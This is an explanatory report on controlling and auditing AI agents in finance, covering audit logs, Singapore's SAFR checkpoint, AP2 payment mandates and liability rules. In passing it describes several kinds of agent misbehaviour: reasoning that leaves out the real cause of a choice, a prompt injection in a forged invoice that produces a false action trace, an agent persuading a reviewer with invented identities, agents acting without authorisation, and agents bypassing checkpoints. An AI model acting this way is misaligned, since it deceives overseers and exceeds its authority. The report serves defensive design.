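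Zhao describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. The approval must name the recipient and the file. One email went to a press address after a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, and the agent logged the click. But the authorisation server, which another team runs, held no approval for that email. If the server's records are complete, this email shows that the firm broke its policy. For another email, the server had lost its records for the hour in question, so the auditor could only report that it was unknown whether the email had been approved.

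A single unapproved order disproves the claim that every order was approved. To support the claim, the auditor needs a complete list of orders from an independent source and a matching approval for each one.

A broker is better placed than Zhao's firm in this respect, because its orders are also recorded outside the firm. US brokers and exchanges report orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database for regulators. The SEC proposed in November 2026 to take direct control of the database but keep the reporting largely unchanged, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. A broker can also compare its agent's log with the exchange's confirmations every evening and investigate any discrepancy, such as 412 orders at the exchange but 411 in the log.

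Emails and changes to client records have no such outside counterpart, so the firm would have to send every one of these actions through a gateway that another team controls and that writes its own log. This works only if the agent has no other route. An agent that can also send messages through a web browser could bypass both the gateway and its log.

Zhao accepts a single approval for a batch of actions, as long as it names what is in the batch, and notes that asking people to approve every action separately may encourage automation bias. A principal could approve ten small rebalancing orders together, and an auditor could still match each order to the approval.

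In the proofs, Zhao assumes that the independent system records events accurately and that the agent's team cannot change the records. A small broker whose only engineer runs everything would struggle to meet the second condition without an outside company. Zhao has not tested the method on a working agent. Even with perfect records, an auditor would know only that someone used the principal's account to approve those exact values. To judge whether the principal understood them, the auditor would need the screen copy, the times and the planted errors that a lender might use on its loan officers.

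### The agent's written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Because this text exists before the trade, unlike an explanation requested afterwards, a firm may be tempted to file it as the reason for the trade.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, tested how complete such reasoning is. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

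For the tuition order, this means the agent could write two careful paragraphs about tax and fees even if it actually chose the fund because it was first in the list. The paragraphs could be accurate and still leave out the reason for its choice.

Later work at Google DeepMind was more encouraging. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues argued that a model's written reasoning is more revealing when the model cannot do the task without it. In their tests, models had trouble hiding what they were doing on such tasks unless the researchers gave them a lot of help. If so, an agent's written steps for a tax calculation across 40 separate purchases would be fairly good evidence of how it reached the total. Its stated reason for preferring one of two similar funds would be weaker evidence, because it could have made that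 choice without writing anything. Both papers tested models that are now old, and the rates for current ones may differ.

The agent's written reasoning can still reveal mistakes. If it describes a 41-year-old client as retired, for example, the firm has found a mistake that probably affected the proposal. But the agent may have left out a bad reason, even if the text looks sensible. The log should therefore label the reasoning as text from the model and keep it separate from the prices, rule results and confirmations that other systems recorded. Some AI developers supply only a summary of the reasoning, which the log should label as a summary.

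A firm that needs to know what influenced an agent could repeat the tuition case 100 times with the funds in different orders and count how often the choice changes. If the agent picks whichever fund comes first in 70 of the runs, the list order affects its choice, whatever explanation the agent gave. The result describes how that version of the agent tends to behave and cannot prove what happened on 10 November, but it is stronger evidence than the agent's own account.

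### Privacy and the cost of keeping everything

A fuller log reveals more about clients, and one that contains every prompt would be an attractive target for thieves. The tuition entry contains a client's email, her holdings and her family's plans, and an agent that searches a mailbox for one message may copy twenty others into its inputs. Under the SEC's amended Regulation S-P, a broker must notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their personal data, including at a supplier. Saurack adds that if an AI tool draws on client data, the firm's duty to protect that data may extend to the tool's supplier.

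Both kinds of storage that Rule 17a-4 allows make it harder to remove unnecessary data once it is in a required record. On unalterable storage, the firm cannot erase a medical detail that the agent copied by accident. Under the audit-trail alternative, the firm can delete the detail from view but must still be able to re-create the original record. The best time to remove such data is therefore before it enters the record.

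One useful method is to store each document once, in a system with tight access, and put only its location and hash in the log. The hash lets an auditor confirm that the document is the one the agent read. However, a hash can expose a short item such as a US social security number, which has only nine digits, because a computer can quickly hash all billion possibilities and find the match. Adding a long secret value to the item before hashing prevents this. If the firm deletes a document, it cannot recover the contents from the hash.

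Zhao similarly argues that the second, independent record should hold only the fields an auditor needs to decide whether the firm followed its policy. For the tuition order, the approval system needs the account, the fund, the quantity and the price limit, but not the client's reason for selling.

Storing text probably costs little. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each entry takes up 200 kilobytes, it produces about 100 gigabytes in a year of 250 trading days. At an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte a month, three years of entries would cost about $9 a month to store. Screen recordings would need far more space, and an archive that meets the SEC's standards costs more than ordinary storage. Most of the expense will likely come from searching the records, reviewing them and handing them to regulators or opponents in court.

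Published estimates of recordkeeping costs vary widely. The SEC estimates that storage under Rule 17a-4 costs the average broker about $5,000 a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms*. SIFMA (2026), the industry's main trade association, complains of "massive over-retention" and "extraordinary costs". It wants firms to keep only communications that involve registered persons, broadly the staff who hold a securities licence. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules* reports that firms in SIFMA's survey expected this change to cut volumes by 15 to 45% and save the largest of them up to $5.5 million a year. The SEC's figure is an average across some 3,300 brokers, while SIFMA's is the top of a range from firms that want the rule relaxed, and neither isolates the cost of AI logs.

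According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, SIFMA's proposal also lists "inputs to and outputs from AI platforms and tools", apparently among the records firms would no longer have to keep. Not keeping them would be reasonable when an employee asks a chatbot to shorten a memo, but an agent's inputs and outputs include the instruction and the proposed action. Without those, nobody can tell whether the approved order was the one the client asked for.

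It would be better to decide what to keep by whether the agent acted. The firm could keep the complete entry for every order, client message and changed record for at least three years, along with rejected proposals, which are the best evidence that reviewers sometimes refuse approval. It could delete abandoned drafts and irrelevant search results after a few months. Until the status of prompts is settled, a cautious broker will probably keep them for three years as well.

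## Singapore's SAFR framework: checking each action before it runs

An audit log records what an agent did, but the money may be gone before anyone reads it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with financial firms on a way to check each action just before it happens. They published it on 3 July 2026 as a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" is when software is operating, rather than being designed or tested.

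Eight industry members, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, helped write the 22-page paper, according to Boksic's *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (2026), which quotes it at length. The paper is not regulation, and Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is not supervisory guidance and does not indicate what future guidance will contain. MAS does not run a SAFR service, so a firm that wants the checks has to build or buy them.

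Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) nevertheless advises firms to expect questions about SAFR in inspections, because MAS's earlier AI frameworks also began as voluntary documents written with industry. This is a prediction that the paper's disclaimer does not support. But an inspector can ask any firm how it controls its agents, and a firm that follows SAFR would have an answer.

The paper starts from an overly broad claim, quoted in Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, that approving each action has become "operationally impossible" at the volume and speed of agents' decisions. One employee could review all 1,000 of the insurer's monthly invoices in about half their working time. The claim is more convincing for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

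MAS and the firms also identify three gaps in existing controls. Firms test a model before launch and audit its results afterwards, but nobody checks an action at the moment the agent takes it. When software does escalate a case, it often sends an email or puts a flag on a dashboard, with no deadline and no record for an auditor. And each firm has built its own safeguards, which do not work with other firms' safeguards.

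### From proposal to decision

Under SAFR, an agent cannot act until it has submitted a structured record called the governance envelope. The envelope states what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains. One field describes the action, including details such as the amount and the account. Another, the action trace, lists the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.

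The checkpoint first confirms the agent's identity by comparing the envelope with a register of the firm's agents. Boksic notes that the register is of little use if an agent and a developer look the same in the system's traffic. Agents that belong to customers are a separate problem. Singapore's three local banks do not yet let them into accounts, and MAS plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol for them, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*

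Next, the checkpoint looks in the controls repository, a rulebook that software can read, for the rules that apply. These come from regulation, the firm's policies, product terms and users' mandates. Many can be checked with a definite answer, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit. Others deal with problems specific to AI, such as whether the evidence is good enough, and checking them often gives only a probability.

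Controls of that kind produce both false positives and false negatives. Suppose one catches 80% of forged invoices and wrongly flags 3% of genuine ones. If five invoices in 1,000 are forged, it will flag four of them along with about 30 genuine invoices, and miss one forgery.

The disposition engine then applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes, and the audit log records the decision.

### Deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe

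The engine's choice depends on five factors: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly a mistake could hurt a customer, how sensitive the action is for regulatory purposes, and how unusual it is. Fintech News Singapore describes the four outcomes. The triggers in this table are only examples, since each firm sets its own, depending largely on what extra reviews cost.

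| Outcome | What happens | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The action does not run | The payee is on a sanctions list |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person's decision | The firm has never paid this payee |
| Auto-execute | The action runs immediately | A routine payment is within every limit |
| Observe | The action runs immediately and the system flags it for monitoring | A payment is within every limit but unusual |

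Under SAFR, a person must approve an escalated action before it runs (human in the loop) but only monitors an observed one (human on the loop). The firm's rules determine which actions are escalated, so a firm could adopt the whole framework and still have a person approve very few actions.

Observation is risky for payments. If an agent makes an instant payment, the flag reaches the monitor after the money has left. In 2022, the teams watching Citigroup's London orders received hundreds of alerts but did not stop the sale. Observation is better suited to actions the firm can undo, such as moving money between two of its own accounts. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, also counts reversibility among the main factors in an agent's risk, along with the agent's autonomy and the range of actions it can take.

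The engine needs data on normal payments to detect an unusual one. A new agent has no history, so the firm would have to use the payment records of the staff who did the work before, or escalate more cases for the first few weeks.

### Three treasury payments

A hypothetical fund manager in Singapore uses an agent to manage its cash. The agent's mandate allows it to pay approved payees up to S$1 million per payment and S$3 million a day in total. On 12 August it proposes three payments: one to the firm's own account at another bank, one to a new custodian (a company that holds the fund's securities), and one to a consultancy to settle an invoice.

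| | Transfer to own account | Custodian's fee | Consultancy's invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | S$800,000 | S$350,000 | S$20,000 |
| Agent's identity | Matches the register | Matches the register | Matches the register |
| Amount within limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payee | Approved | New | On a sanctions list |
| Outcome | Auto-execute | Escalate | Deny |

The prohibited payment is the smallest, so a firm that checked only amounts would have sent it.

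The outcome can also depend on what the agent has already done that day. If it proposed the S$800,000 transfer a third time, the total would be S$2.4 million, which is within the mandate but odd enough to observe. A fourth transfer would bring the total to S$3.2 million and exceed the daily limit.

Only the custodian's fee goes to a reviewer, who might receive the following:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
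|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay S$350,000 today to the custodian's account ending 4471 |
| Agent's reason | First quarterly fee under the new contract |
| Evidence | The signed contract and the invoice |
| Action trace | Read the invoice, copied the account number from it, searched the approved payees and found no match |
| Rule that applied | Payee rules, version 12: a person approves the first payment to any payee |
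| Deadline | 16:00, after which the system cancels the proposal |

The action trace is the most useful line because it shows that the account number came from the invoice, which a fraudster could have forged. The reviewer should therefore phone the custodian on the number in the contract. A summary stating that the fee matched the contract would have been true but given the reviewer no reason to call. The deadline is also useful, provided that silence never counts as approval.

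According to the passage Boksic quotes, the log must contain the envelope as submitted, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. The list doesn't include the reviewer's decision or the bank's confirmation. The fund manager should add both. Otherwise, its log will show that the custodian's fee was sent to a reviewer for approval, but not whether the reviewer approved it or the bank paid it.

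The system also logs the refused payment. If the agent proposes three payments to sanctioned companies in a week, compliance staff will want to know where the invoices are coming from.

### Changes after the decision

A correct decision to allow a payment can go out of date before the payment is sent. Muro's *After 'Allow'* describes an agent that prepares a $42,000 payment to an approved supplier. The payment passes every check and joins a queue. Three minutes later the firm puts the supplier under fraud review, and two minutes after that the payment comes up for execution.

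Finance chiefs are tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*. This would not help in Muro's case, because only the supplier's status changed, not the payment.

The firm therefore needs to run the rules again immediately before releasing the money. Akka, which sells software for running agents, says SAFR's engine repeats its check at every step. If the reviewer approves the custodian's fee at 14:20 and the bank sends it at 16:00, the system should check the sanctions list at both times. If the second check fails, the system should cancel the payment even though the reviewer approved it.

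### What the case studies cover

The white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, the payments firm Ant International, the digital-currency company Circle, the banks OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and the insurer Manulife. MAS's media release, reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), describes three groups of uses. In payments and treasury, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments that support compliance reviews. In client work, they produce insights and draft material for staff to use.

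The release says the agents improved efficiency and made reviews faster and more consistent, but it gives no figures. It does not report how many wrong actions the checkpoint stopped, how many correct ones it delayed or what it cost to run. It also does not compare the results with those of the staff or software that previously did the work.

Two of the three groups are also easy cases, because the agent only writes an assessment or a draft, which an employee can correct before it affects anything else. Payments are a much harder test, because a wrong decision at the checkpoint can send money to the wrong account.

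A firm could get better evidence by running old payments through the checkpoint without sending any money. For example, it could plant 200 errors among 20,000 past payments, then count how many errors the checkpoint stops and how many good payments it holds up. MAS's new Future of Finance Institute, which will support pilots and trials in a test environment, would be a good place to publish the results.

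### Rules that software can read

SAFR depends on somebody turning the firm's policies into code, which is easy for payment limits. CapFence's *Protect Payments With Thresholds*, the documentation for a tool that checks agents' actions, does this in a few lines. They block transfers above $50,000, require approval for other transfers above $1,000, and allow anything smaller.

A $60,000 transfer is above both the approval and block thresholds, so the tool has to give the block priority. The rule also checks each transfer separately, so it needs to be paired with a limit on the total, like the fund manager's daily limit.

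Many financial rules are harder to turn into code. For example, a bank must not mislead its clients, but no list of forbidden words would catch every misleading letter. SAFR's AI-specific controls can estimate whether a draft is acceptable, but the estimate can be wrong. The firms in the wealth management and client examples avoided much of this difficulty by giving their agents narrow tasks and approved content. Where a rule requires judgment, the safest code recognises the situation and escalates it.

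Charltons Quantum compares the checkpoint to a second person's approval, with the reasoning written as code. Whoever writes that code has a lot of power. An employee who types S$10 million instead of S$1 million into the fund manager's limit approves every payment up to that amount, while a reviewer who misjudges a payment gets only that one wrong. Changes to the rules therefore need maker-checker at least as much as large payments do. Without it, staff could loosen an agent's limits as casually as Citigroup's traders changed theirs.

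### When the agent describes its action wrongly

The agent writes the envelope describing its action, so the checkpoint may approve a false description. Software can catch a wrong account number by comparing the envelope with the instruction to the bank.

A false account of the agent's checks is harder to detect. Suppose the custodian's invoice is a forgery, with hidden text instructing the agent to report that it has confirmed the account number. This attack, called prompt injection, works because an agent can mistake text in a document for an instruction. The action trace would then list a confirmation that never happened, and everything else in the envelope would be consistent with it. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attack can produce a false trace that is consistent throughout.

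SAFR provides partial protection against false statements by an agent. Its AI-specific controls test the integrity of the envelope and the quality of the evidence. According to Akka, the system also verifies where the envelope came from, which can prove which agent wrote a statement but not that the statement is true. The audit log must be "independent of any party with an interest" in how people later describe events, so an agent cannot keep the log of its own actions.

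Boksic proposes comparing the trace with a separate record of the requests the agent sent to other systems. Treblle, which published the article, sells software that makes such records, but the idea is sound, and the experiment Zhao cites supports it. Here, the separate record would contain no sign of the confirmation, so the checkpoint could refuse the payment. The record would not show that the invoice was forged, because the agent did open it. The reviewer's phone call is still the best protection against forged invoices.

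An agent may also mislead its reviewer without an outside attacker. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. A reviewer should therefore have at least one piece of evidence from a source the agent cannot write to, such as the firm's contract file.

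### Routes around the checkpoint

Firms can connect an agent to SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent's own software produces an envelope before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems.

Native integration can capture the agent's reasons, but a faulty agent might act without submitting an envelope. A gateway receives the request even if the agent submits no envelope, though it may have little information about why the agent made the request. With both, the firm could refuse any request that arrives without an envelope.

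The agent may still be able to bypass the gateway, for example through an employee's login or an old connection that nobody closed. Boksic reports that 17% of the connection points Treblle tracks were live but received no legitimate traffic. The figure comes from one supplier's data, but such leftovers can be costly, as forgotten code was for Knight Capital.

SC Media describes how easily an agent can use such a gap. A man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, so the agent cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him and could not undo it.

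The remedy is to have the receiving system enforce the limits. The fund manager's bank connection could accept only instructions that carry the checkpoint's digital signature, which covers the exact amount and account. The agent would hold no password for the bank. To test this, the firm could regularly try to send S$1 using only the agent's login. If the payment goes through, the agent can bypass the checkpoint.

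The fund manager also has to decide what happens when the checkpoint breaks down. Payments should stop, because otherwise they would go through unchecked. But some payments cannot wait until the next day, so the firm needs two people who still know how to make them by hand.

### Singapore's guidelines on AI risk

Firms in Singapore can ignore SAFR, but MAS does expect them to follow its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which it issued on 7 October 2026. These cover all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. They take effect in two stages, as The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) and Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) explain:

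| Date | What firms must have in place |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Oversight by the board and senior management, a process for identifying AI use, and risk assessments |
| 7 October 2028 | Controls such as human oversight, testing and cybersecurity, management of outside suppliers' AI, and adequate staff skills and technology |

By the first date, a firm needs an inventory of its AI systems, including their approved uses, their training data and the people accountable for them. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that the risk assessment must consider how much autonomy each system has. If the fund manager's agent moves from recommending payments to making them, its risk rating should therefore rise even though the model is the same.

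Controls should be proportionate to the risk. A basic policy, such as a ban on entering confidential data, is enough for an AI tool that proofreads emails. MAS expects much stricter controls for credit decisions and insurance underwriting. The firm also remains accountable for AI that it buys or rents. If the firm cannot reduce the risk from a supplier's AI to a level it is willing to accept, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing that AI. A fund manager whose agent makes payments therefore needs another way to make them, since it might have to suspend the agent.

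SAFR could supply some of the evidence that a firm meets these expectations. Its log would show which actions the firm escalated and which rules it applied, but not whether the reviewers were competent or had enough time. Fintech News Singapore, reporting a reply by MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong, describes the framework as a potential approach to managing agents' actions. The industry has also produced a broader toolkit for applying the guidelines, under an MAS project called MindForge.

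MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for AI agents. By then, some firms may have months of SAFR logs, with counts of escalated, refused and mistaken payments that the 2026 media release did not include.

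## Agent payments: approval given in advance

A fund manager can put a checkpoint between its own agent and its bank. A shopper's agent, however, has to satisfy a seller, a bank and often a card network, none of which saw the shopper give the instruction. The shopper may also be asleep when the agent pays. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines message formats for this situation. The shopper approves limits in advance, and the agent later shows the other parties signed proof of that approval.

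Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure logins. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group now working on it, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Google explains that the current version, 0.2, added purchases made when the customer is absent. Few firms seem to use AP2 yet. Lumar (2026), which sells software for analysing websites, found early pilots in July 2026 but no verified outside deployment in production.

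### What the customer and the agent sign

Suppose on a Monday a customer asks a shopping agent to buy two standing tickets to a concert for under $200 when sales open on Friday morning. The agent drafts the limits on the purchase but cannot approve them. A "trusted surface" must show them to the customer and obtain consent, for example with a fingerprint. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. It can still display a wrong limit, because the agent may have made a mistake in the draft.

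AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the approval into a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay. Each is "open" while it contains only limits, and "closed" once it authorises one exact purchase.

| Record | Who signs it | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | The customer, on Monday | Acceptable items, quantities and sellers |
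| Open Payment Mandate | The customer, on Monday | Price range, and if needed the payees, cards and dates allowed |
| Checkout | The seller, on Friday | The actual items, price and terms |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The agent, on Friday | Agreement to that checkout |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The agent, on Friday | The exact amount, payee and card |
| Receipts | The seller and its payment processor, on Friday | Whether they accepted each mandate |

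A customer who is present on Friday sees the final price and signs the closed mandates personally, which is close to ordinary online shopping.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the signed text. The open mandates identify the agent's key, so a thief who copied them could not use them with a different agent. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the seller's checkout, which ties the payment to those tickets.

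AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows the company that provides the agent to obtain the customer's consent on its own screen and sign on the customer's behalf with its own key. This is simpler because customers need no special credential, but if the agent made a mistake, the company that provided it would also be vouching for the approval. A signature from the customer's phone or banking app would be better evidence, for the same reason that a broker should not let the agent's team keep the approval records.

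### What the seller, bank and card network check

On Friday the agent puts two tickets at $89 each in a basket. Fees add $12, for a total of $190, and the seller signs the checkout. The agent signs the closed mandates and sends the payment pair to the credential provider, which is the bank or digital wallet that holds the card details. The provider, along with the card network if there is one, checks the signatures and confirms that the customer's limits allow this seller and a $190 total. The provider then issues a payment token for this purchase only.

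The agent sends the seller the token and the two Checkout Mandates. The seller confirms that the hash matches its own checkout and that the tickets fit the customer's limits. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout before taking the money.

All these checks must run in ordinary code, even if the seller uses an AI agent to talk to customers. If the code does not recognise a type of limit, it must treat that limit as failed. The seller can then ask the customer to come back and approve the purchase directly. This is much safer than how Citigroup's order system handled a missing price.

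The bank sees the price limit but only a hash of the items. The seller sees the items but normally not the price limit, which is useful because a seller who knew the limit might charge just under it. In AP2's sample purchase, the limit is $200 and the shoes cost $199. However, only the seller checks the items at the time of sale, and the seller profits if the sale goes through. A seller that skipped the check would take a risk, because anyone who obtained the mandates in a dispute could repeat the check.

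Code can check a price more easily than a preference. In the documentation's example, a customer wants concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 has no standard limit for distance from a stage. The agent could list acceptable ticket codes instead, but the seller may not have published them by Monday.

Even a limit like "under $200" can be misread. AP2's price range applies to the whole payment, so the screen should say "$200 in total" in case the customer meant $200 each. The documentation defines the range in whole cents, so $200 is written as 20000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. The example for a separate limit on total spending seems to be in dollars. A developer who confused the two units could set a limit 100 times too high, an error similar to the London trader's entry of 58 million in the wrong field.

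A limit on one purchase also does not prevent a second one. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless the earlier attempt was rejected, but the agent's own software must enforce this. Banks, networks and processors may refuse duplicates, but the specification does not require them to. For repeat purchases, the customer can set a frequency and a total budget, and whoever checks the budget must add up the earlier payments. It would be sensible for banks to count one-off purchases too.

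The customer may change their mind on Wednesday. AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows and that the agent offer a way to manage active mandates. The sample mandate lasts an hour, but the ticket mandate has to last four days. Version 0.2 does not specify how a cancellation would reach the seller or the bank.

### Mastercard's scheme

Mastercard's Agent Pay is a commercial service on one card network, whereas AP2 is meant to work with any kind of payment. Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token and uses Verifiable Intent, a record format that Mastercard developed with Google. Verifiable Intent links the customer's identity, the instruction and the agent's action in one tamper-resistant record, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. Mastercard designed the format to be compatible with AP2 and has also contributed it to the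 FIDO Alliance.

The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports a live transaction in which an agent used Agent Pay to buy a cup of coffee on instructions the customer had given earlier. The transaction shows that the messages work, but it is a weak test of how disputes would be handled, because customers are unlikely to dispute such a small purchase.

If every network had its own format for approvals, a seller might need to support several. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, is developing a common framework that would let card companies and sellers see what a customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

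### The EU rule on amount and payee

EU law may require more than a valid AP2 mandate. The current payments directive, PSD2, requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, which means the customer has to provide two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the customer must be able to see both, and changing either invalidates the authentication code.

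Suppose the concert is in Dublin and the limit is €200. The customer can name the ticket seller on Monday, which meets the payee requirement. But €200 is only a maximum, and the actual amount, €190, first appears on Friday in a mandate that only the agent signs. On a plain reading, the customer's advance approval does not meet the rule by itself. The law firm Ashurst says that strong authentication is required when an agent initiates a payment for a customer. Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* quotes another law firm, Pinsent Masons, which considers the requirements poorly suited to agents that make many payments for one person.

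There are several possible ways to make the ticket purchase comply:

| Route | How it would work | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the final price | The customer authenticates €190 on Friday | The tickets may sell out first |
| Block the maximum | The customer authenticates a block of exactly €200 on the card, and the named seller takes €190 | The rule assumes that the customer is starting the payment |
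| Let the seller collect | The customer authenticates an agreement on Monday, and the seller charges the card later, as with a subscription | The agent decides when to buy, so the seller may not count as starting the payment |
| Use an exemption | The bank skips authentication, for example for payments up to €30 or to a payee the customer has listed as trusted | The bank may refuse, since it generally bears the loss if the payment was unauthorised |

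Confirming the final price is the safest option in law, but it gives up most of the benefit of letting an agent act alone and could wear customers down. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, warned of "consent exhaustion" at a FIDO conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Blocking the maximum looks like the best fit for tickets, because the customer approves a real amount and a real payee and can't lose more than that amount. A regulator would still have to accept this method for agents.

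The EU is about to replace PSD2. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the Payment Services Regulation (PSR) on 29 October 2026, and the European Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. If Parliament approves the text, the main rules will probably apply between November 2028 and January 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Neither that article nor The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) lists a rule for AI agents among the main changes. According to A&L Goodbody's *PSD3 and PSR*, new technical standards will replace Regulation 2018/389 and revise the exemptions. Those standards would be a natural place to say whether a customer can authenticate a maximum amount.

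Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer a check that the payee's name matches the account number before a euro transfer, and the PSR will extend this to all credit transfers. A mismatch triggers only a warning that the customer can override, and an absent customer cannot read it. An agent that makes transfers should therefore have to stop at a mismatch and wait for the customer.

### A dispute over the wrong night

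In the $200 example, suppose the band plays on Saturday 12 and Sunday 13 December. The customer asked for Saturday, but a fan page had the dates wrong, so the agent drafted a mandate for the Sunday ticket code. The trusted surface showed "Standing, 13 Dec, quantity 2", and the customer approved it without noticing the wrong date. The agent bought two Sunday tickets for $190, and the customer now wants a refund.

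The bank has the Payment Mandates and the payment receipt, but these show the tickets only as a hash. For the details, it has to get the Checkout Mandates from the seller or the agent. AP2 does not yet provide an automatic way to request them or say how long anyone must keep them. If neither party can produce them, the bank can prove that the customer authorised a payment to this seller but not what it was for.

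Here the seller sends them. The bank recalculates the hash, confirms that both sets of mandates refer to the same checkout and compares the receipts. Everything matches, and the records answer some of its questions:

| Question | What the signed records show |
|---|---|
| Did the customer approve the limits? | Someone used the customer's key to approve them |
| Did the purchase stay within the limits? | Yes, two tickets for $190 from an approved seller |
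| Did the seller change the order afterwards? | No, the signed checkout still matches its hash |
| Did the customer ask for Saturday? | Unknown, because the mandates do not include the conversation |
| Did the customer understand that 13 December was the Sunday show? | Unknown |
| Did a web page mislead the agent? | Unknown |

AP2's documentation presents signed intent as protection against agents that hallucinate. It protects against mistakes the agent makes after the customer signs. If the agent had tried to buy $300 seats on Friday, the bank would have refused. But the mistake over the date came before the signature, so the customer signed it too. AP2 instructs the agent to repeat back its interpretation of the request, and showing "Sunday 13 December" in large type might have been enough for the customer to notice the mistake.

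The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes to focus increasingly on whether the customer authorised the payee, amount and timing. A good mandate would settle those points, so the remaining disputes may well be about mistakes such as a booking for the wrong night. To resolve them, an investigator would need the customer's original request, a copy of the approval screen and the pages the agent read. The agent's provider is most likely to have these, and it may not want to hand over evidence of its own mistake.

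The fan page could also have been a deliberate attack. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on limits to contain the damage. In the ticket case, a misled agent should not be able to spend more than $200 on one purchase. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that pay and identifies 12 ways in which a failure in one part of the system can cause harm in another, for example when manipulated text leads to an unauthorised payment. Incidents or demonstrations support some of these, while others remain speculative. The review concentrates on blockchain and online-service payments, so its findings apply only partly to card purchases.

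### Who bears the loss

AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but does not decide who pays. The law is clearest when a thief is involved and least clear when the customer's own agent makes the mistake:

| What happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the customer's card details | The customer owes at most $50 on a credit card | The bank refunds the payment, less up to €50 in some cases |
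| The agent exceeded its limits | Unsettled | Unsettled, though the bank is in a weak position if it did not require strong authentication |
| The agent kept to its limits but bought the wrong thing | Probably the customer's loss, unless the seller or card issuer offers a refund | Probably the customer's loss, unless consumer law allows a return |

Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted by Biometric Update, says that US protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulation. Cardholders' liability for unauthorised use is capped at $50, but a purchase does not count as unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who gave an agent the card and a task may find it hard to argue that the agent had no authority.

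Debit cards could be worse for the customer. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, a customer who lends a card to a relative is fully liable if the relative spends more than agreed, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A court might apply the same reasoning to an agent, although the rule refers to a "person" and software is not one. A signed mandate would help the customer, since the bank could have checked the limit itself.

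Under PSD2, a European bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It must also prove that the payment was authenticated, and a record that the card was used does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. A bank that accepts a loose mandate therefore takes on some risk. Ashurst says it is unclear who is liable if an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads its instructions, and expects more refund claims and disputes in the near term.

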